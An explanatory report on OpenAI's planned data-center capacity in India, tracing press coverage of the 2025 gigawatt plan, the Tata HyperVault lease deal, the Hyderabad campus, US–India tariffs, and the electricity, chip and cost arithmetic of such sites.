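# OpenAI's plans for a gigawatt-scale data center in India

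## What was reported in 2025, and the programs behind it

OpenAI wants data-center capacity in India, and news stories usually put the size of the plan at 1 gigawatt. That figure goes back to a September 2025 Bloomberg report about the company's search for partners. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a smaller initial agreement in *Introducing OpenAI for India* (OpenAI, 2026). It would become the first customer of HyperVault, the data-center business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts and "with potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time". HyperVault now plans a campus of up to 1 gigawatt in Hyderabad, but The Pioneer's article on the project, *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026), does not name OpenAI as a customer.

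Developers measure a data center by the electric power it can draw. One megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and one gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, enough for hundreds of thousands of homes according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI plans to build 1GW+ data center in India* (2025). In an AI data center, much of that power feeds GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. Training, which creates a model, can happen almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. Location matters more for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users, because a nearby machine can answer sooner and because customers' questions and documents pass through it. Many customers therefore ask for data residency, a provider's commitment to store, and sometimes process, their data in a chosen country. To finance a large site, a developer looks for an anchor tenant, the first big customer, whose commitment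 reassures lenders and investors.

### The report of 1 September 2025

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion* (2025) first reported that OpenAI was "seeking to build a massive new data center in India" with a capacity of at least 1 GW and was scouting local partners. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the information was private. The site could be among the largest in India, where Microsoft and Google had already invested in data centers.

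According to the rest of the article, available in Deccan Chronicle's reprint, also titled *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion*, the location and timetable were unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might announce the facility on a visit to India that month, but those plans were not final. OpenAI's representatives declined to comment. Bloomberg's reporters did not name a partner, give a cost, or say who would own the building or whether OpenAI meant to train models there or only run them.

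Palyekar (2025), in *OpenAI plans India data center with at least 1 gigawatt capacity*, relayed the story for Reuters the same day, adding that Reuters could not immediately verify it and that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment made outside business hours. So the only public evidence in September 2025 was one news organization's unnamed sources, and OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the story.

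Other outlets soon reported the project with more confidence. Bloomberg's own headline, which used "Plans", was already slightly firmer than "seeking". SiliconANGLE, also on 1 September, wrote that OpenAI "is expected to build" the data center. A day later, Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI to Build 1GW Data Centre in India Under Stargate Initiative*, wrote that the company was "set to build" a facility that "will provide at least one gigawatt of computational power". (A gigawatt measures electrical power, and the amount of computing it supports depends on the chips.) Republic World's *OpenAI to Set Huge 1 GW AI Data Centre in India* (2025) made the strongest claim, that OpenAI "will install" one of India's largest AI data centers, directly under a summary line that described the talks with partners as preliminary. SiliconANGLE and Jackson both credited Bloomberg, and neither gave another source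 for the project.

Some coverage was more careful. Outlook Business, in *OpenAI Eyes 1-Gigawatt Data Centre in India*, said only that OpenAI was "exploring" the project. It asked where the site would be, how OpenAI would find power and cooling for such a large load on the Indian grid, and whether the company would own the data center outright or have someone else host it. The trade publication w.media, in *Will geopolitics get in the way of OpenAI's Indian expansion dreams?*, advised readers to wait for a formal statement from OpenAI.

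By the end of the month, some coverage had begun to treat the firmer version as established fact. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed "1-gigawatt initiatives in India and the United Arab Emirates" as part of OpenAI's building program. The Emirati project was backed by a public agreement with named partners, while the support for the Indian one was the Bloomberg report.

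The report's detail about Altman did not come true, because his September visit evidently never happened. He had posted about the visit himself, according to w.media, but Firstpost's *OpenAI CEO plans India visit as AI leaders converge* (2026) described his February 2026 trip as the first in nearly a year. On the main point, Bloomberg's sources look well informed, since OpenAI did find an Indian partner and the two companies named 1 GW as the ceiling. The word "build" now looks less accurate, because under the Tata agreement OpenAI is a customer in someone else's data center.

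### Stargate and OpenAI for Countries

Bloomberg described the Indian site as part of Stargate, a name that first referred to a company set up to invest in the United States but whose meaning has since changed. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on 21 January, set out the company's plan to invest $500 billion over four years in US AI infrastructure for OpenAI, including $100 billion immediately. The first equity came from OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI.

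By September 2025 the same companies were using the name more broadly. *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites*, a joint statement that SoftBank (2025) published, describes Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity. A gigawatt in India would equal about a seventh of that, and the 100 MW that OpenAI has agreed to take from HyperVault about a seventieth. Readers who see "Stargate" on a project abroad can therefore infer that OpenAI counts the capacity toward its program, but not that SoftBank, Oracle or MGX has put money into it.

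*Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025), published that May, describes the program as an initiative within Stargate for foreign governments that want similar infrastructure, with a goal of ten projects in its first phase. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* reports that the idea followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, where several countries had expressed interest in their own Stargate, and that OpenAI and the participating governments would both provide funding. By the time of the Bloomberg report, OpenAI counted more than 30 interested countries.

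OpenAI offers to help a partner country build data centers on its own soil, which the company links to "the sovereignty of a country's data". It also offers citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and to uses such as health care, education and public services. OpenAI and local investors put capital into a national fund for start-ups. In return, the country invests in expanding Stargate worldwide and so, by the company's account, in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI stands to gain computing capacity that others help to finance, along with a foothold among the country's public services and businesses. Under this arrangement, money can flow into the United States as well as out of it.

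OpenAI promised to act "in coordination with the US government" without defining what that involves. It has pitched the program partly as a way for the United States to lead in AI and counter China. The US government can also limit such projects because it controls exports of the most advanced American chips. Outlook Business noted that OpenAI's foreign sites have had to work within those controls, and that India had not faced the same blanket restrictions as some other markets, which might make hardware easier to obtain.

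The program's first project, in Abu Dhabi, includes all of these elements. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the agreement possible. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States as its part of what OpenAI called "dual investments", and was to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. But Jackson reported unease in Washington over Abu Dhabi's ties to Beijing and the advanced American chips the site would use.

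The Abu Dhabi project also shows how widely the reported sizes of a single project can vary. Bloomberg described a 5 GW facility there, of which OpenAI would use 1 GW. OpenAI announced a 1 GW cluster, with 200 MW expected to go live in 2026. All three figures are correct. The 5 GW is what the whole site may one day draw for all its users, the 1 GW is OpenAI's planned share, and the 200 MW is the first stage of that share. Anyone reading about a "1 GW data center" in India needs to know which kind of figure it is. HyperVault's campus in Hyderabad and OpenAI's option with Tata are both described as 1 GW, but the matching figures alone don't show that they refer to the same capacity.

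It was uncertain from the start whether India was part of OpenAI for Countries. SiliconANGLE called the connection unclear, while Outlook Business took it as given. OpenAI later described its agreement with Tata as part of "our global Stargate initiative" and named the wider package OpenAI for India. The announcement does not mention an Indian government investment in Stargate, a joint start-up fund or coordination with Washington, and the partner is a private business group. As published, the arrangement looks more like a commercial contract under the Stargate name than the exchange between governments and OpenAI that the company set out in May 2025.

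### Why India

The most obvious reason for a data center in India is the number of users there. In 2025, India was already OpenAI's second-largest market by users, and Altman said in August that ChatGPT use there had quadrupled in a year. OpenAI had registered a legal entity in the country, was hiring, planned a New Delhi office, and sold an India-only subscription, ChatGPT Go, for about $4.50 a month. By February 2026, OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users in India.

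A large user base explains OpenAI's interest in India but does not by itself explain a data center there, since Indians were already using ChatGPT in great numbers without one. According to the Bloomberg article, a site in India would help OpenAI provide customized chatbots and "allay fears of data transfers out of the country". SiliconANGLE and Jackson also cited lower latency, meaning a shorter delay between a question and its answer. SiliconANGLE added that some business customers must store data locally to comply with security and privacy rules.

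These explanations were sensible, but in 2025 they came from journalists, because OpenAI had declined to comment. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in February 2026. It wrote that local capacity would let its most advanced models run in India with lower latency while meeting residency, security and compliance requirements for "mission-critical and government workloads". This describes inference, and OpenAI did not mention training new models in India in that statement.

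Latency seems the weaker of these reasons. OpenAI had advertised that the Abu Dhabi cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, a range that includes both Delhi and Mumbai. A data center in India would be closer, but for most chatbot users the time saved would be small compared with the time a large model needs to generate its answer. A cluster in the Gulf, however, cannot meet the needs of a bank or ministry that must keep its data inside India.

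In February 2025 Altman met India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. According to Reuters, Vaishnaw wrote on X afterwards that they had discussed India's strategy of creating "the entire AI stack", from GPUs through models to apps, and that OpenAI was willing to collaborate on all three. By his account, computing hardware was on the agenda seven months before the Bloomberg report. By then, according to the text in Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI had also committed to work with the government on the $1.2 billion IndiaAI Mission, which supports Indian language models among other things. That commitment did not oblige OpenAI to build a data center, but it gave the company a reason to be seen investing in the country.

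### The tariff dispute

The report appeared at a bad time for relations between the United States and India. Trump had just raised the US tariff on Indian goods to 50%, citing India's trade barriers and its purchases of Russian oil. The tariff did not directly affect the project, because a data center in India would import chips and sell computing, not ship goods to the United States. The risk was political, because OpenAI had promised to coordinate its foreign projects with the US government while looking for partners in a country the US was punishing.

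On 6 February 2026 Trump removed the half of the 50% tariff that concerned Russian oil, after India committed to stop importing that oil, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Removes India's 25% Russia-Related Tariff After Deal* (2026). That left 25%, which the US had promised to cut further to 18% under a framework for an interim trade agreement, according to *President Trump Lowers IEEPA Based Tariffs on India* (2026), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. OpenAI and Tata announced their agreement twelve days after the 6 February cut. The improvement in relations is unlikely to have hurt, but the search for partners had begun when relations were at their worst, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement connects the two events.

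After the February framework, the Supreme Court overturned the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair trade practices. In July 2026 it set an additional 10% duty on Indian goods over forced labour in supply chains, exempting about 45% of India's exports to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *US Lowers Tariff on Indian Goods to 10%* (2026). The two governments resumed talks because of these changes, according to PTI's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026).

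On 25 November Washington proposed a new 25% tariff on India over what it regards as excess industrial capacity. The rate would fall to 17% if India concludes a trade deal. Reuters' *Trump's Proposed India Tariffs* (2026) noted that India, unlike other countries, had yet to reach one. A senior US official said in The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026) that the new duty would not be added to the one for forced labour. Hearings on the proposal begin on 25 January 2027, and Dey (2026), in *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks*, expects the final decision after them.

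## The Tata agreement: who builds, who pays and who rents

By December 2025, three months after the Bloomberg report, OpenAI's search for an Indian partner had led to Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the information-technology arm of the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. Outlook Business' *OpenAI in Advanced Talks with TCS to Bring “Stargate” Compute to India* relayed a report from the Indian business daily Economic Times that OpenAI was in advanced talks to lease at least 500 MW from TCS's HyperVault to train and run models. Senior TCS executives were in the United States to settle commercial terms, and an announcement might come by the end of the year. Neither company had confirmed the report.

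The story was right about the partner and that OpenAI would rent the capacity, but OpenAI's agreement starts at 100 MW, a fifth of the reported minimum. The companies may have scaled back their plans during the talks, or the newspaper's sources may have been counting capacity that ended up in the option to expand. Tata executives reportedly did not want to depend too heavily on one customer while they courted others, so HyperVault may have wanted to start small.

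### HyperVault's owners and business model

TCS makes its money from IT services, which need little capital, and investors had questions about its move into data centers. Its executives answered them in a call on 31 October 2025 (transcript in TCS, 2025). Deepesh Kiran Nanda, who now runs HyperVault, said the business would build only against firm demand. Samir Seksaria, TCS's chief financial officer, expected phases of 100 to 200 MW each, with the full gigawatt taking five to seven years. An anchor customer, either an AI company or a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Microsoft or Google), would take most or all of the capacity, and any remainder would go to Indian businesses and the public sector. OpenAI's 100 MW is therefore the smallest phase HyperVault planned to build, and OpenAI is the kind of customer it needed before it could start.

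HyperVault belongs to TCS and TPG, an American investment firm. The terms are in TCS's stock-exchange filing of 20 November, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025). The two companies agreed to invest up to ₹18,000 crore (180 billion rupees, or about $2.1 billion at the time) over several years. TCS provides 51% of the money and TPG provides the other 49%, which is ₹8,820 crore, or about $1 billion.

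The 51:49 split refers to the money invested, and the shareholdings may differ. TPG expects to own between 27.5% and 49% of HyperVault, which would leave TCS with between 51% and 72.5%. Part of the investment is in preference shares that later convert into ordinary shares, which may explain the wide range. TCS has control in any case because it can appoint most of the directors, while TPG can appoint at most two. Neither owner may sell its stake to an outsider for three years. TCS also made HyperVault its exclusive vehicle for data centers in India, with some exceptions.

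The ₹18,000 crore is equity, the owners' own money, and HyperVault plans to borrow more. Nanda put construction costs near ₹45 crore per megawatt, before interest, on the October call. At that rate, OpenAI's 100 MW would cost about ₹4,500 crore, which a quarter of the equity commitment would cover without any borrowing. A full gigawatt would cost far more than TCS and TPG have promised, so HyperVault needs lenders. Seksaria expected "long-term committed annuity revenues" from tenants and an annual return in the mid to high teens, in percentage terms, on each phase.

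HyperVault's standard product is "passive" capacity, meaning a building with power, cooling and network connections where the tenant installs its own servers. According to Seksaria, TCS would consider "active" capacity, which includes the computing hardware, only under special arrangements with anchor customers. Under a passive lease, OpenAI or whoever finances its hardware would buy the GPUs. HyperVault would collect rent, earn a margin on electricity and typically pass on networking at cost. OpenAI's contract may follow this model, but OpenAI, as an anchor customer, could also negotiate an exception.

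HyperVault will hire contractors to do the construction. Nanda promised competitive bidding, with no guaranteed work for Tata companies. But in TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), Aarthi Subramanian, TCS's chief operating officer, said that the partners by April 2026 included Tata Power, Tata Projects and Tata Communications, alongside GE, Honeywell, ABB and Siemens. So even if OpenAI's rent gives HyperVault only an ordinary return, other parts of the Tata Group may profit from building, powering and connecting the site.

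### The February agreement

OpenAI announced the deal at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Its announcement is dated 18 February 2026, and TCS's press release, from Mumbai, is dated 19 February. TCS described "a multi-year partnership to develop AI infrastructure in India" between HyperVault and OpenAI. TCS will develop 100 MW in the initial phase, "with an option to scale to 1 GW".

The two companies described the other 900 MW differently. OpenAI wrote of the "potential" to reach a gigawatt, which commits nobody to anything, while TCS wrote of an "option". An option is normally a right that one side holds and the other must honor, usually with a price, conditions and an expiry date. If OpenAI holds such a right, HyperVault may have to keep land and power available for capacity that OpenAI can later decline. If expansion needs the consent of both sides, "option" means little more than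 "potential". TCS did not specify who holds the option or what would trigger it.

Neither announcement gives the rent, the length of the lease, the site, the start date or the chip supplier. On the October call, an analyst had asked whether HyperVault's leases would run for nine years with a six-year renewal, or for three terms of six years. Seksaria said only that they would be long. Nanda estimates that the equipment should run for at least 15 years before a major overhaul, so a short lease would leave HyperVault needing a new tenant well before then. TCS also agreed in the same quarter with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to bring AMD's Helios racks to India. On the April call, Subramanian listed that deal directly after the OpenAI agreement but did not connect the two.

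In June 2026 Meta agreed to lease a 168 MW data center from Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, according to *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026). As in OpenAI's agreement, an Indian conglomerate builds and an American company rents, with a first phase of between 100 and 200 MW and an option to grow. But Meta and Reliance gave more detail, naming the site, Jamnagar in Gujarat, and disclosing that Meta will pay the full cost of power and water. OpenAI and TCS could presumably have published the same details if they had settled them by February.

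Tata will also pay OpenAI for software. The group plans to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, and TCS intends to use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI wrote that the rollout would begin with "hundreds of thousands of TCS employees" and extend across the group over several years, while TCS promised access for only several thousand Tata employees. TCS may have been describing just the first batch. The two companies will also sell AI systems to other businesses together. OpenAI is therefore HyperVault's tenant, TCS's supplier and TCS's sales partner. Without the prices, outsiders cannot tell whether one side made a concession on the rent in return for something else in the package.

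Two months later, HyperVault was still working out many details with its customers. On the April call, K Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, listed "customer commitments, land parcel finalizations and partnering agreements" among the quarter's progress. Subramanian said talks with cloud and AI companies had moved on to site checks and "commercial structuring", with each customer looking for roughly 100 to 200 MW. These remarks were about HyperVault's customers in general, so OpenAI's terms may have been further along. Subramanian again mentioned OpenAI's 100 MW and the option, but gave no location.

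TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), from 9 July, does not mention OpenAI. Krithivasan mentioned HyperVault once, to say that its partnerships had helped TCS win two very large IT-services deals, and no analyst asked about it. He also announced partnerships with two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI. The Anthropic partnership includes 50,000 licenses. OpenAI's absence from one call is weak evidence that anything had gone wrong with the data center, but the new partnerships do show that TCS was not tying itself to OpenAI as its only AI supplier.

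### Navi Mumbai and Hyderabad

HyperVault told investors in October 2025 that it was looking for land in Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, New Delhi and Pune. A HyperVault project of about 120 MW in Navi Mumbai, described in January 2026, would be about the right size for OpenAI's first phase. Size is the only reason to connect the two, since TCS's executives did not place OpenAI there in their prepared remarks in April or on the July call.

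TCS announced the larger project on 5 September 2026, saying that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to ₹70,000 crore, or $7.41 billion at the exchange rate in The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026), a Reuters story. The land is the firmest part of the plan, because HyperVault will build in phases as customers appear. Both the gigawatt and the ₹70,000 crore are therefore upper limits. According to Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026), HyperVault's deal with the state is a memorandum of understanding. Such documents usually record intentions without binding either side.

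The ₹18,000 crore that TCS and TPG have promised would cover about a quarter of the campus's maximum cost, and only if HyperVault spent all of it in Hyderabad. Lenders and the unnamed partners would have to supply the rest.

The campus matches OpenAI's option in size and is aimed at "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers", a description that fits OpenAI. But TCS named no tenant in its release, and the passages of its regulatory filing quoted in The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) don't name one either. Telangana's IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, traced the project to a conversation in Davos in January between the state's chief minister and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata's holding company. That was a month before the OpenAI announcement, but the talks with OpenAI were probably under way by then, so the timing doesn't show whether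 the campus is meant for OpenAI.

HyperVault's plan to reach a total of somewhat more than 1 GW across all its sites is a better guide. If OpenAI took a full gigawatt, almost nothing would remain for anyone else, and HyperVault would depend on one customer, which Tata's executives reportedly hoped to avoid. The 100 to 200 MW per customer that Subramanian described also suggests a campus with several tenants, and OpenAI may well be one of them. To give OpenAI the whole site, HyperVault would have to abandon the approach its owners have described so far.

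The completion date is also uncertain. *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) gives 2 June 2028 as the target for the inauguration, but TCS's release does not include a date. 2 June is the anniversary of Telangana's statehood, which would make it an attractive day for a ceremony. A first phase could plausibly open by then, since Nanda allowed 18 months for construction once land is available, and 18 months from the September announcement is March 2028. If Seksaria's five to seven years still hold, the whole campus would not be finished until the early 2030s.

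When OpenAI could move in depends on the same arithmetic. Seksaria expected HyperVault's first revenue around the 2027–28 financial year, which ends in March 2028. If OpenAI's 100 MW goes to Hyderabad, construction would have had to start almost immediately to meet that date. A site elsewhere with land ready in the spring of 2026 could open in late 2027.

### Other Stargate projects in 2026

When OpenAI and Tata announced their agreement, OpenAI was still expanding its plans. It was raising more than $100 billion and had increased Stargate from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI partners Tata Group to build 100MW AI data centre in India* (2026). By April it was limiting its spending ahead of an expected stock-market listing, and the plans for two of its European projects changed within a week.

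On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes a company statement that the project would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Energy costs could matter in India too. Under HyperVault's usual model the tenant pays for electricity plus a margin, so expensive power would raise OpenAI's bills. Nanda told investors that HyperVault could supply power for less than the grid currently charges. If he is right, India has an advantage that Britain lacked. The UK case also shows how little a public commitment to Stargate binds OpenAI, which could stop there while saying it was still exploring the project.

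The Norwegian project is a closer parallel because, as in India, another company was building and OpenAI was to be the tenant. Nscale, a company that rents out AI computing, was developing the campus, at Narvik, originally for OpenAI, and it was marketed as part of Stargate. OpenAI negotiated for capacity but did not reach an agreement, and on 15 April Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional Nvidia chips there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

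OpenAI's plans in India are further along than its plans in Norway were. HyperVault and OpenAI have announced an agreement, and TCS, a listed company, repeated the 100 MW figure to its shareholders in April. But they announced a partnership with no public site, rent or start date, which may fall well short of a signed lease. In Narvik, the developer lost its intended tenant and kept building. HyperVault could likewise fill the Hyderabad campus with other customers, so construction there would not by itself be evidence that OpenAI is coming.

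OpenAI is still leasing data centers, however. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the 20-year lease that OpenAI announced on 17 August for a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own and operate the campus, supported by at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. The first 800 MW of computing capacity, eight times what OpenAI has agreed to take in India, should come online in 2028, and construction should run through 2032. The spring cutbacks were evidently selective, and OpenAI was still willing to make very large commitments where another company would own the site. The Tata agreement works the same way, which counts in its favor.

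The Ohio lease has a protection that OpenAI and TCS have not announced for India. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW with its credit, and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. Without a similar guarantee, HyperVault's lenders would have to rely on OpenAI's finances and the chance of finding another customer. TCS can carry some of that risk itself, since it held $5.3 billion in invested funds at the end of June and its share of the HyperVault commitment is about $1 billion. But the risk still gives TCS good reason to build 100 MW first and wait for a binding commitment before starting on the other 900 MW.

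## What a gigawatt needs: electricity, water, chips and money

A data center that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. That is just under half a percent of the 1,847.9 TWh India generated in the financial year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Power's *Power Sector at a Glance*. A real site would use somewhat less, because its load varies.

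A gigawatt would add almost two-thirds to the capacity of India's existing data centers, which was about 1,575 MW in August 2026, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* (2026). The research firm Wood Mackenzie, as quoted by the Indian broker 5paisa, counted 2.2 GW of data centers in 2025 but only 275 MW of AI capacity. By that count, OpenAI's first 100 MW would equal more than a third of India's AI capacity that year.

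### From megawatts to GPUs

An Nvidia DGX GB200, a rack with 72 B200 GPUs, uses about 120 kilowatts (kW), according to SiliconANGLE. Dividing 1 GW by 120 kW gives about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 GPUs.

That assumes all the power reaches the computers, but some goes to cooling and some is lost as heat in transformers and batteries. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power its computers use. At a PUE of 1.25, a site drawing 1 GW has 800 MW for computing, enough for 480,000 GPUs. If the gigawatt refers to computing load alone, as capacity figures in data-center leases often do, the site holds 600,000 GPUs but draws 1.25 GW from the grid.

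| | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year at full load | 0.876 TWh | 8.76 TWh |
| Share of India's generation, 2025–26 | 0.05% | 0.47% |
| Compared with India's data-center capacity, August 2026 | 6% | 63% |
| B200 GPUs, if all the power goes to computing | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| B200 GPUs at a PUE of 1.25 | 48,000 | 480,000 |

SiliconANGLE used the same rack to conclude that a 1 GW site could host "at least 59,000" B200s. This often-repeated number is about ten times too low, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. It is close to correct for 100 MW, so anyone who relies on it could mistake the chip count for OpenAI's first phase for that of the whole gigawatt.

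SiliconANGLE expected Nvidia's next chip, the Blackwell Ultra, to be faster and possibly to use more power. If a rack of 72 drew 150 kW, 1 GW of computing load would support 480,000 GPUs instead of 600,000, though the site might still do more computing. HyperVault may not finish its Hyderabad campus until the early 2030s, and by then the B200 will be long out of date, so the numbers in the table are a guide to scale. Even the lowest of them is more than the 38,231 GPUs that Millennium Post's *Power demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32* reports for the government's IndiaAI Mission.

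### The grid connection

India as a whole has enough electricity. When demand peaked at about 245 GW in 2025–26, the grid fell short by only 28 MW, according to the Ministry of Power. The shortages are local, according to Bloomberg Tax's *India Moves to Lure Data Centers Despite Land, Energy Challenges*. Many of the lines that would deliver power to a site cannot carry enough for a 1 GW campus, and the state-controlled companies that would have to upgrade them are financially weak, partly because they must sell power cheaply to farms and households.

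A large customer can wait a long time for a power line even where the rules make someone else pay for it. In Maharashtra, the state that includes Navi Mumbai, the transmission company must pay for the network that connects customers at the highest voltages, unless they want a dedicated line. But MERC's *Order Case No. 75 of 2025* (2025), a decision by the state's electricity regulator, describes large customers who had to use lower-voltage lines because the transmission company had not built higher-voltage ones. The distributor put losses on the lower-voltage lines at 7.5%, compared with a little over 3% at the higher voltage.

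Competition for grid connections is growing, but it is unclear by how much. In March 2026 the government expected data centers to need 13.56 GW by 2031–32. In July the power ministry projected 26.3 GW from AI data centers alone, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). In August a minister's reply gave a figure of about 17 GW, according to Indian Infrastructure. The July figure covers projects that developers have proposed to state authorities, according to BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032*, and many will presumably never open. The government is expanding the grid, with 154 interstate transmission projects under construction.

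### What the electricity would cost

TGSPDCL, the distribution company that serves Hyderabad, lists Telangana's 2026–27 rates in its *Retail Supply Tariff schedule, Cross Subsidy Surcharge for FY 2026-27*. An industrial customer connected at 132 kilovolts or more pays ₹6.65 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), plus a monthly demand charge of ₹500 per kilovolt-ampere (roughly a kilowatt). The energy rate is ₹1.50 higher from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 6 to 10 p.m., and ₹0.50 lower from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m.

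A data center that runs around the clock pays an average of ₹0.33 per kWh above the base rate because it can't move its work to cheaper hours, as a factory can. The demand charge, spread over every unit, adds another ₹0.68. The total is about ₹7.70 per kWh, before electricity duty and fuel surcharges. At full load, that is about ₹670 crore a year for 100 MW ($71 million at the September exchange rate) and ₹6,700 crore for 1 GW. If TGSPDCL classified the campus as a commercial customer, the rate would be ₹1.15 per kWh higher, adding about ₹1,000 crore a year for 1 GW.

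Maharashtra's distributor, MSEDCL, gave its prevailing industrial tariff as ₹8.12 in the 2025 case. According to Lokmat Times, industrial customers get a rebate between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. of 15% from April to September and 25% in other months. The regulator's 2025 order also added a 25% surcharge from 5 p.m. to midnight. For a constant load, the rebate and surcharge nearly cancel out.

Maharashtra's electricity rates have been hard to predict. The Bombay High Court threw out the regulator's 2025 rate order because the public had not been properly consulted, and the Supreme Court gave the regulator 12 weeks to rehear the case, according to Deccan Chamber of Commerce Industries & Agriculture's *MERC Order dated 25th March 2026* (2026). The new order left rates broadly stable, The Hitavada's *MERC’s final review order gives relief to household consumers, farmers* (2026) reported. Three weeks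 later, MSEDCL announced in *Commercial Circular No. 354* (2026) that the tax on industrial and commercial electricity would rise by 9.9 paise (about a tenth of a rupee) per kWh, which would cost a 100 MW site nearly ₹9 crore a year. Under HyperVault's usual lease, the tenant would bear such changes.

A large customer can also buy power directly from a generator and have it delivered over the public grid, an arrangement called open access. TGSPDCL then charges industrial customers at the highest voltages ₹1.62 per kWh to make up for the subsidies their bills would have funded. The state's regulator raised several such charges for 2026–27, according to Mercom India's *Telangana Hikes Open Access Charges, Retains Existing Retail Power Tariff*.

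HyperVault has promised to supply power for less than the grid charges, which therefore leaves it about ₹6 per kWh to cover generation, transmission, storage and all other costs. That looks possible on average. The Maharashtra regulator found that over the two years to early 2025, power on India's exchanges cost ₹2.84 per kWh between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and ₹3.71 in the early morning. But it cost ₹6.36 between 5 p.m. and midnight, so HyperVault needs to find cheaper power for the evening to keep its promise.

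### What "green energy" would have to mean

TCS announced that the Hyderabad campus would use "green energy and water-neutral design principles". The easiest way to support the green energy claim is to buy as much renewable electricity over a year as the campus uses. Telangana offers this through a green tariff, which adds ₹0.66 per kWh, or about ₹580 crore a year for 1 GW. At night, however, the campus would still run on whatever plants were supplying the grid.

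In India those are mostly coal plants. Sources other than fossil fuels made up 53% of generating capacity in March 2026, but solar panels and wind turbines stand idle for much of the day. Coal supplied 73% of the electricity generated in the first three months of 2026, according to Down To Earth's *India’s power sector sees slower growth, rising renewables and grid stress*. Renewables supplied 16.6% over the whole financial year, according to S&P Global.

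A stricter claim would be that clean generation matches the campus's electricity use in every hour. If solar power covered the eight hours from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., a 1 GW site would need 16 gigawatt-hours from batteries or other clean sources for the other 16 hours. Solar alone would require about 5 GW of panels, assuming they average a fifth of their rated output over day and night, and more to cover battery losses and cloudy weeks. Wind and hydropower would reduce the need for storage.

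The site also can't rely on the grid to store its surplus power for free. Some states let customers "bank" surplus renewable power, feeding it into the grid and drawing it out later. Maharashtra's 2025 order allowed customers to use power banked in solar hours only in other solar hours of the same month. The March 2026 order revisited those rules, but the reason for them remains, because demand is still high after solar generation stops. On 14 July 2026 it reached 253 GW at 10:28 p.m., only 17 GW below that month's afternoon peak, according to Power Foundation of India's *Monthly Snapshot India Power Sector* (2026).

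*Hyperscaler Heaven*, an October 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that Indian grid operators cut off 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar generation in the second quarter because the lines could not carry it. That is enough electricity to supply a 1 GW data center for about eleven months. Rhodium concluded that data centers will need additional, probably more expensive, sources for reliable power at all hours.

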